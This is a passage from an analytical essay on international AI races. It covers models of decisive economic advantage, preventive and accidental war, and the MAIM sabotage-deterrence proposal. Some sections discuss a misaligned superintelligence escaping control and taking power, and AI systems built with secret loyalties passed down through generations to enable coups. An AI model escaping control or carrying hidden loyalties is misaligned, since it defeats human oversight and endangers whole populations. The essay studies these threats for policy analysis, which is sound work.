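*Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly size feeds growth. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and two economies start at 3 and 2, so the first is 1.5 times as large as the second. The first is 6 times as large after 30 years and 51 times as large after 33 years. Soon after that, the equation gives an infinite size, so it can describe only a limited period.

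Countries that trade grow together, so a country would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise that share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. The objection it finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the technology. American AIs would be most profitable when directing workers and machines in places like Germany, so much of the new manufacturing would happen there, and other countries would learn from it. To prevent this, the US government would have to block some of American companies' most lucrative sales, even to friendly democracies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with such a concerted effort.

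Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models the same problem for RAND. In a simplified version of his model without hardware shortages, two gaps between leader and follower change over time: the gap in AI quality, *x*, and the gap in how widely they use AI, *z*.

d*x*/d*t* = *λ*₁*x* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *λ*₂*z*

A lead in AI can last without an intelligence explosion if better AI is used more and a state learns enough from that use. If *λ*₁ is positive, a lead in quality grows on its own, as when AI improves AI. If it is negative, rivals catch up by copying, unless other effects outweigh this. *β* measures how much a state learns from using AI, and *ρ* measures how much an improvement in AI increases its use. Even when *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both negative, the gaps in quality and use grow if *βρ* is greater than *λ*₁*λ*₂. For example, if both *λ*s are −0.2, values of *β* and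 *ρ* just above 0.2 are enough.

Only about a fifth of Sytsma's simulations ended with the follower catching up. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the assumptions, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are weak evidence of how likely dominance is, because they depend on the values Sytsma chose for *λ*₁, which is positive when a lead reinforces itself. Sytsma drew *λ*₁ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so five-eighths of the draws were positive, and those draws produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The model also assumes that the AI works reliably and never escapes control.

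Sytsma tested what happens if the follower begins restricting the leader's chips and supply chains once the leader is five times richer than the follower. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it.

### Can rivals catch up in time?

Rivals have usually copied advances in AI quickly. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Forethought observes that OpenAI's announcement, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made such systems easier to reproduce. A state can also steal a finished model, and according to *Against racing to AGI*, current security could not prevent this.

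A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace. If the leader made years of progress in a few months, the secrets spies brought home would be out of date, and its AIs would be better at keeping hackers out. This argument is more convincing for ideas than for models, because a spy who copies a model's weights gets the latest result of all that research at once and can run it the same week.

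Factories are much harder to steal than software. ASML has kept its lead in chip-making machines for many years because the machines depend on thousands of specialised parts and on skills that its suppliers built up over decades. A follower that stole a model but had few chips could run far fewer copies than the leader. The third premise is therefore weak if the leader's advantage is in software, but stronger if it is in hardware.

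### Does the state control its AI?

Everything so far assumes that the AI does what the state wants. If it is misaligned in the way Cotra describes, the state's victory may give it an opportunity to take power. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy that it leads. But a superintelligence that escaped control might take the top position instead. By then the victorious state might also have disarmed the countries that could have helped to resist the AI.

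A government may also depend on the company that built the AI. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* points out that the ability to develop new models and knowledge of their weaknesses are concentrated in the leading laboratories. A government could seize the computers, but it would still need people who understand the models running on them. Even if a state appears to control its AI, the actual control may rest with a few executives or officials.

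### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not achieve world domination. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes this to Stalin's recognition that the Western countries could easily outvote his side in the United Nations. The Soviet Union also supported the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and began its blockade of West Berlin that June.

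One explanation is that the advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, none of them kept assembled. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect this to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought a ruthless United States could have dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

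The other explanation is that Americans did not want to use the advantage. According to Pimpale, some senior officers proposed a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond planning exercises. President Eisenhower later said of nuclear war, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, when American intelligence still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The bomb closely followed an American design that spies had supplied.

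The episode is good evidence that a large technical lead does not automatically lead to domination, but it is weaker evidence that AI could not produce domination. Eisenhower objected to the number of people who would die, and that objection would not apply in the same form to a state that could disarm its rival by cyberattack. Bostrom also argues that human leaders are reluctant to risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, and that an AI might not share this reluctance. Restraint may therefore be less likely if leaders leave the decision to AI.

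### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that winning an AI race would bring a decisive advantage. They argue that even after AI methods are invented, developing useful products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limits. They compare AI with electricity, since American factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

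Narayanan and Kapoor also think power matters more than intelligence. They argue that people already use tools to do what their brains cannot, and that people with AI tools would keep pace with AI in most work. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections, because much of the outcome is chance. On this view, each of the first three premises fails or becomes much weaker, because a better model would help a country only as fast as its hospitals, ministries and factories could change, and rivals would have decades to catch up.

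They see no simple reason for states to compete by cutting safety either. When a country adopts unsafe AI in its power grid or hospitals, most of the accidents happen at home. They compare this to nuclear power, which produced no race like the one in nuclear weapons.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disputes six of their claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict limits apply to its progress. The evidence since 2025 is mixed. AI has advanced in mathematics much faster than we would expect if it were only gradually assisting human experts, but mathematical proofs don't require building permits or clinical trials. If AIs could run laboratories and robot factories as well as they now do mathematics, the comparison with electricity would be much weaker.

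Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, saying that it needs separate analysis. Their argument is therefore strongest against a sudden economic takeover and applies least to the military dangers that worry defence ministries most. If its commanders are frightened enough, an army can also adopt a technology faster than a hospital can.

### If one state wins

A dominant state could forbid other countries to build advanced AI, inspect their data centres and punish those that refused, all without conquering them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for the worst case, in which a state uses its advantage to undermine another country's survival. A milder winner might share medicines and cheap energy, but other countries could not force it to keep its promises.

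Earlier empires did not last, partly because their technology spread, their subjects rebelled and their rivals grew. To make its dominance permanent, a state would have to prevent all of this, keep advancing while holding everyone else back, and survive changes in its own leadership. Forethought suggests that a state could also secure its position by claiming most of the energy and materials in the solar system, once that became possible.

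Someone inside the winning state might first seize control of that state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that every past ruler has needed other people's cooperation and that AI would remove this need. The Soviet officials who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, an order that robot soldiers loyal to one person would have obeyed.

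Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AIs that openly obey only their leader.
- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. Each generation of AIs would help to build the next and could pass the loyalty on, until armed forces were using them.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, design weapons, spread propaganda and break into military computers.

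A coup in one country could lead to permanent rule over the world. The new ruler could replace every remaining ally with AIs, so nobody inside the country could resist. If the country also had a decisive lead, the ruler could gain control over other countries. The ruler could then build AIs that would pursue the same aims indefinitely, which would remove the problem of death and succession that has ended many dictatorships.

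Each of these steps could fail. The AIs might refuse to help if developers had trained them to obey the law and checked that the training worked. Armed forces that bought AI from several suppliers would be harder to capture all at once. The AIs might also be misaligned, in which case the ruler would hold power only until the AIs took it. If the ruler controlled only one of several states, the others could stop the regime from becoming permanent. A world with two strong powers therefore gives some protection against a permanent dictatorship, though it is dangerous in other ways.

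International rivalry makes a coup more likely because it gives governments a reason to put AI into their armed forces before the safeguards are ready, and to merge competing companies into one secret project. Davidson and colleagues advise against such centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks. A coup could in turn make world domination easier. Forethought thinks that competing American companies would spread the technology abroad for profit, but a small group with obedient AIs could forbid it.

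### If nobody wins

Even if two or more states remained roughly equal for decades, people could lose control without any AI or dictator seizing it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how this might happen. In its main story, companies automate their management. The automated companies make decisions faster, take business from the rest, and increasingly trade with one another. People no longer understand what this network is doing or whether it still benefits them, and any company that leaves it is replaced by another. The network eventually uses up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, clean water and oxygen.

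*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and governments. It argues that these institutions serve people reasonably well partly because the institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an employer needs workers. If AI does this work, people lose the bargaining power that came with it, even if they can still vote. States funded by oil revenue are a partial parallel, since rulers who do not depend on taxes can more easily ignore the public.

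Rivalry between states makes this process hard to stop. A government could pass a law requiring that humans, not AI, make certain decisions. But if a rival handed those decisions to AI and grew two percentage points faster each year, the ratio of its economy to the careful country's would rise by about 80 percent in 30 years. The effect could be much quicker in war, where a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who does not.

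Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, replied to Critch that AIs that truly served their owners would warn them about such an outcome and help them avoid it. The story would then depend on alignment failing. This reply is strong for companies within one country, whose owners could ask their government for rules that bind everyone, but weaker for hostile states. Aligned AIs in Beijing and Washington might both advise their governments to agree on limits, but also warn them that the other side could cheat.

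Narayanan and Kapoor question whether keeping humans in control of AI, though slower, would be a competitive disadvantage. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and later closed, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, so companies have a commercial reason to keep people in charge. But regulators helped to punish the careless companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies faced much less pressure because people could not easily trace the harm to its cause. States have no such regulator, so careful control would have to win through better results alone. The damage from delegating decisions to AI might also appear only after people had lost the ability to reverse it.

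### Does it matter who wins?

Aschenbrenner thinks it matters enormously which state builds superintelligence first. If superintelligence gives its owner power over everyone else, the owner's political system could decide how people live everywhere. The Chinese Communist Party allows no organised opposition, censors the press and has used mass surveillance and detention in Xinjiang. The United States has elections, courts that can rule against the president, a free press that can expose abuses, and democratic allies who could press it to share power. None of this guarantees good behaviour, but someone who had to live under a single dominant state without knowing their place in it would have good reasons to prefer the one with more limits on its rulers. This argument assumes only that such limits make tyranny less likely, and does not require Americans to be better people.

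The case against lasting dominance begins with alignment. If neither country can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference which one built it. It also makes no difference if AI is a normal technology that gives neither country a decisive advantage. Who wins therefore matters most between these two cases, where AI is powerful enough for a state to dominate the world with it and a government can still control it.

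Even in those cases, the winner may no longer have the institutions that made it preferable. Courts and elections restrain a president partly because officials and soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and AI could remove that restraint. A democracy that won by putting its most powerful technology into one secret project would have weakened its safeguards when it most needed them. The comparison should therefore be between the governments that would exist after the race, which may be more alike than the two that exist now.

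Someone can care who wins and still think that racing is a mistake. Suppose a state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at *v*. If neither races, each has an even chance of coming first and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. If one races alone, its chance of coming first rises to 80 percent and the risk of disaster to 20 percent. With these invented numbers, racing is the better choice whenever *v* is below about 0.66, so a fairly modest preference for one's own side would be enough to favour it. If racing raises the risk to 30 percent, it is the better choice only when *v* is below about 0.35.

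But if the rival responds by racing too, each state's chance of coming first returns to 50 percent and only the extra risk remains. Both states are worse off for any *v* between 0 and 1, however much each prefers its own victory. Chinese leaders could make Aschenbrenner's argument with the names reversed and cite the American statements about "global dominance" in support.

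## Sabotage, preventive attack and accidental war

A government that expects to lose the AI race may attack the likely winner, which could start a great-power war before anyone has built human-level AI. Such an attack would be preventive, because the attacker fights now for fear of being weaker later. A preemptive attack responds to an enemy attack that seems about to happen. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not. Writers on AI often call both kinds of attack "preemptive".

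Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves and the people who work on them. The methods he lists range from hacking and quiet sabotage to assassination and missile strikes. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against rivals' nuclear programmes.

### Why a shift in power can cause war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational governments should nearly always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two reasons why they sometimes fail. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal exists but at least one side would have reason to break it later.

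Suppose a leader and a laggard dispute something worth 1. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning all of it, and each would lose 0.15 from the war whether it won or not. Each therefore expects 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 from fighting. Both would prefer an even split, which gives each 0.5.

Now suppose the leader is about to build an AI that will cut the laggard's chance of winning a war to 10 percent. The leader will then expect 0.75 from a war, so the laggard can keep at most 0.25 in a settlement. The laggard does better by fighting now, for an expected 0.35. The leader would promise it half of everything forever to avoid that war, but once the leader has the AI, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and no court can enforce it.

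In this example no deal can last if the laggard's chance of winning falls by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 0.30. If the chance fell only from 50 to 25 percent, the leader would still accept a deal that left the laggard as much as 0.40, and peace would be possible. A rival's growth therefore leads to preventive war only if the shift in power is large compared with the losses from fighting and the leader cannot bind itself to a deal. The leader could partly solve this problem by handing over something it could never take back, such as a large stock of chips, but the gift would have to be worth at least the missing 0.10.

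Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism can produce preemptive attacks. If striking first raised either side's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, each would expect 0.55 from doing so. No settlement that divides a total of 1 can give both sides 0.55, so neither can trust the other to wait. Powell also applies the mechanism to bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. An American demand that China close its largest data centres would be another example, because agreeing would leave China less able to resist the next demand.

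### What would have to be true for AI

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem. For a laggard to attack, four things have to be true:

1. It can see how far the leader has got.
2. It believes that the leader's AI will be decisive.
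3. It thinks that force can stop the leader.
4. It is willing to accept the likely retaliation.

Let *b* be the laggard's estimate of the chance that the leader, if left alone, will take away its independence, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this. Let *r* be the chance that an attack leads to a major war, and *D* how many times worse that war would be than losing independence. An attack is worthwhile only if *bs* is greater than *rD*. If *b* and *s* are both 0.5 and *D* is 2, the risk of a major war must be below 12.5 percent. If the laggard has more doubt about both the threat and the attack's success, so that *b* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3, the limit falls to 3 percent, and an attack is a bad bet unless a major war is very unlikely.

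On the first premise, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will watch American AI closely and argues that American projects are probably not secure enough to prevent it. But China may not fear what it sees. The paper also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. If so, China would have strong reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to bomb them.

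The second premise is a belief, so what leaders are told can change it. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reads RAND research as showing that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Explaining to politicians how much AI could change the world might therefore make them more willing to attack. Clark still finds it hard to defend keeping them uninformed. A government that first learned this during a crisis would also have less time to think about it.

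Force works better against an AI programme's hardware than against its models and expertise. Missiles can destroy a data centre, and a chip factory would take years to replace. But a state can store copies of a finished model in many places, and its researchers remember how they made it. An attack is therefore most useful before training is complete, but that is also when there is the least evidence that the AI will be decisive.

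The threat of retaliation is the largest obstacle to a preventive attack. In his chapter of the Kreps collection, Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The militarily weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A state that is behind in AI has little need to attack unless it expects AI to make its nuclear weapons useless, and even then its enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own.

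Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This reverses the usual account, in which the lagging state attacks. It makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have new weapons that make an attack more likely to succeed.

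### China's bomb, Osirak and the programmes nobody attacked

Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that China could rebuild what it lost.

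On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later. American analysts had estimated in August that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, partly because they did not know that it was already producing highly enriched uranium.

Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not strike back. But inspectors had been visiting the reactor, and it was poorly suited to making bomb material in secret. The raid removed one route to a bomb but strengthened Iraq's motive to build one. Saddam Hussein then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which was harder to detect. By one account, it grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000. The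 programme ended only after the Gulf War of 1991.

In other cases, states considered an attack but held back. India studied a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but feared that Pakistan would bomb Indian reactors in return. In 1994 the Pentagon planned an attack on North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but the Clinton administration knew that North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul and negotiated instead. Both Pakistan and North Korea later tested nuclear weapons.

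Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, like the Osirak raid, hit countries that had no nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation seems to have mattered more than how alarming the programme was. That suggests restraint between the United States and China, since each could do far more damage than Pakistan or North Korea could then. But people who expect superintelligence to be decisive think it would threaten to end American independence, which a Chinese bomb did not. There is no historical case of a lagging country that believed it had only months to avoid losing everything.

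### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose that the threat of sabotage can be a source of stability, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI, so the state will sabotage the project before it is finished. If every government knows this, they argue, none will gain by making such a bid. They think MAIM already describes the situation between the superpowers.

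They propose a ladder of responses, so that a state can show its alarm without going straight to war:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and spying on their staff and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, openly hacking data centres or power plants |
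| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. They also doubt that a state could protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still bribe or threaten the staff.

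To be stable, the arrangement needs several things:

- Both sides know the steps of the ladder and believe that the other is willing to climb it.
- They can tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service, with the help of inspections as well as spies.
- They keep large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences.
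- They keep large stocks of AI chips away from reckless governments and extremists.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will buy time and give governments a reason to accept inspections, but they do not expect it to last for decades. As a precedent for leaders considering such attacks, they cite American planning against China's nuclear weapons program, although the United States decided not to attack.

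### Can a rival see a bid for superintelligence?

Sabotage deters the right projects only if a state can find them. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch but may be poor guides to progress. A new algorithm can matter as much, and satellites cannot detect it. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model surprised senior officials in Washington. AI work is also spread across many companies and sites. Spying meant to monitor a rival can easily become theft that speeds up the spying state's own project.

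A state could miss a real bid and lose everything, or it could attack a harmless project. If, for example, one suspicious project in 20 were a real bid, and an intelligence agency correctly identified 90 percent of the real bids but wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless projects, only about a third of its alarms would be right. A government that attacked in response to an alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project, even though the agency would be very good by the standards of the missile gap.

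Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to allow each other's inspections. The first point is true, but poor intelligence does less harm when a state has no plan to act on it. On the second, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a believable threat to obtain them. The state could get around this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary data centres or power grids, but that is much closer to blackmail than to self-defence.

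### Where would the threshold be?

Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counts this clear line among the reasons nuclear deterrence works. For AI, Hendrycks and his colleagues propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AIs do AI research without human help.

MIRI objects that this line comes very late, when a state may be weeks from the result it fears. A developer could also approach the line gradually, handing a little more of its research to AI each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war. And because AI's research abilities improve along with its general programming skill, a company could come close to the line while building a commercial product. The objection has become stronger since MIRI made it in April 2025, because AI does a growing share of research at the leading companies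 and no government has treated this as a reason to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work even when red lines are vague. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks, and an early act of sabotage would also be a warning.

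The cyberattack comparison is weaker than it looks. A state gives up very little by not attacking American power stations, so it can easily stay far from the line. A state that stayed equally far from intelligence recursion would have to stop using AI for much of its research, at great cost to its companies. Because moving towards that line is profitable, people will want to know where it is.

### Would the threat be strong enough?

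MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined rival. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

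Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to a threat of sabotage or defies the threat and is attacked. Suppose a successful programme would be worth 100 to a state and costs 5 to attempt. If the only penalty is losing the programme, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds more than 95 percent of the time. To deter such a state, a rival would have to threaten something else the state values, which means escalating towards war.

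Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. If rivals most strongly threaten projects that use the riskiest methods, a developer may choose safer methods, and it will have to spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on going faster. This is a reasonable defence, but it is more modest than the original claim that no power would dare to attempt a monopoly.

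### Would it make war more likely?

The most serious criticism of MAIM is that it risks escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace. During the Cold War, neither side gained by attacking first because the other could survive the strike and retaliate, whereas under MAIM each side must stay ready to attack first. In an earlier essay, Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other with near-paranoid intensity.

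Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence and compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike China, could not threaten American cities with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja also regard sabotage as self-defence, because they consider a bid for total dominance a form of aggression. Beijing and Washington, however, would each apply that description only to the other's project.

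Mazarr proposes that the two countries instead promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make those programmes harder to destroy, by dispersing data centres and keeping spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience to deter attack. Such resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, under which states would leave their projects exposed.

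A protected project gives a rival less reason to attack, because an attack is less likely to work. But protection takes years to build, and a rival that expects to lose its chance may attack before the work is finished. It may also see the construction as proof of a bid for dominance. Protection therefore looks safest if both countries add it gradually, well before either is close to superintelligence. If AI progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, they may have time to do so.

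### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing to build superintelligence can also give a rival a reason to attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman ask what China would do if racers were right to assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know it. Their argument has three parts.

An American AI that could defeat China would have to undermine China's nuclear deterrent, so Chinese leaders would see the project to build it as a threat to their country's existence. They would have reason to attack the project unless they did not understand it, did not know about it or expected to win the race themselves. If governments are well informed, as the argument assumes, Chinese leaders would understand the project. They would also probably know about it, because it would be enormous. If they expected to win, the race would be close, and the United States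 might lose it.

The second part is about control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, and people are most likely to lose control of it when its abilities grow that fast. The third part is about liberty. An AI that could overpower foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. A democracy would win only if it avoided war, kept control of its AI and remained a democracy.

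This reply works against anyone who holds both assumptions, but not against someone who wants to race for a weaker reason, such as the moderate economic and military benefits of a lead in AI. Those benefits would give China much less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept this, since they distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead.

They also have to explain why China would risk American nuclear retaliation by attacking. They answer that Beijing might hope to keep the fighting limited by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Even if that hope were mistaken, it could still lead Chinese leaders to attack.

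A small gap between competitors makes preventive war less likely, because a laggard that still expects to win has little reason to attack. But in the race models, a small gap often leads to less safety work. A large lead may allow more caution, but it also gives the laggard a stronger motive for violence.

### Is faster development more stable?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in the same collection about whether a quick race would be safer than a slow one. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the danger is greatest before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten it. AGI might then help prevent wars by predicting how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a threat, especially if rival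 governments used similar simulations and reached similar forecasts.

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the speed of the competition is itself dangerous. Cold War stability depended on ideas, agreements and habits that took many years to develop, while the balance in AI could change within weeks. Fast competition also leads developers to cut corners, and a government that thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike first.

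Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments can see much of each other's progress, including test results and the scale of training. She admits that a state which shares this information may lose out to one that hides it. She also expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The abilities of late-2026 models, though uneven, make her estimate look too long.

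The commitment problem is another reason to side with Brundage. If power shifts slowly, the laggard keeps most of what it has for many years, and the two sides can go on adjusting their deal. If the same shift happens in a few months, there is no time to compensate the laggard, which has to decide at once whether to fight. Kreps is right that uncertainty causes wars, but her remedy is really openness. A fast race in secret would have the dangers that both of them describe.

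### Accidental war

Sabotage and preventive attack are deliberate. In an accidental war, leaders fight because of a false warning, a malfunction or a misread signal, though neither side had wanted war. Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. Mistakes and malfunctions are common, but in the past a person still had to decide to attack. AI could make accidental war more likely by leaving people less time to decide or by removing them from the decision.

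Brundage's main example is a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices fall sharply and rise again within minutes. In a flash war, one side's automated defences react to a movement by the other side's, which react in turn, and the fighting becomes serious before any human understands how it began. Unlike stock trades, which an exchange can halt or cancel, a missile strike cannot be undone.

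One cause of accidental war would be haste. A defence ministry that fears falling behind may deploy an AI system before it knows how the system behaves in unusual conditions, which most wars involve. The Pentagon's instruction to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" encourages this.

Older automation has already killed people in this way. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a returning British jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had very little time to decide, fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot killed an American pilot. A Pentagon panel found that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Because the victims were allies, these mistakes did not start a war.

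Shorter decision times make such errors harder to catch. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes, but that was enough time for him to judge that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and he reported the warning as a false alarm.

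Small changes in how reliably people catch false alarms make a large difference over decades. Suppose that three serious false alarms happen each year and officers have a 99.9 percent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through in 30 years is about 9 percent. If faster weapons and excessive trust in software reduce the officers' success rate to 99 percent, the 30-year risk rises to about 60 percent. These numbers are invented, and better AI could also reduce the number of false alarms. But a military that adopts AI mainly for speed is likely to use the time it saves to act sooner rather than to check more carefully.

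A state that feared for its nuclear forces because AI had made them easier to find might put them on higher alert, allow junior officers to launch them, or plan to fire as soon as it detected an attack. These precautions make retaliation more certain but also make mistakes more likely. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

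Fearon also describes how AI might make leaders more cautious. If AI becomes very good at breaking into military computers, a general can no longer be sure a complicated operation will work, because the enemy may already be inside the system. When both sides have this doubt, attacking looks riskier to both.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and an understanding on human involvement in military decisions followed in November 2026. But keeping a person in charge helps less if that person has two minutes to decide and relies on an AI's account of what is happening.

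### Language models in simulated crises

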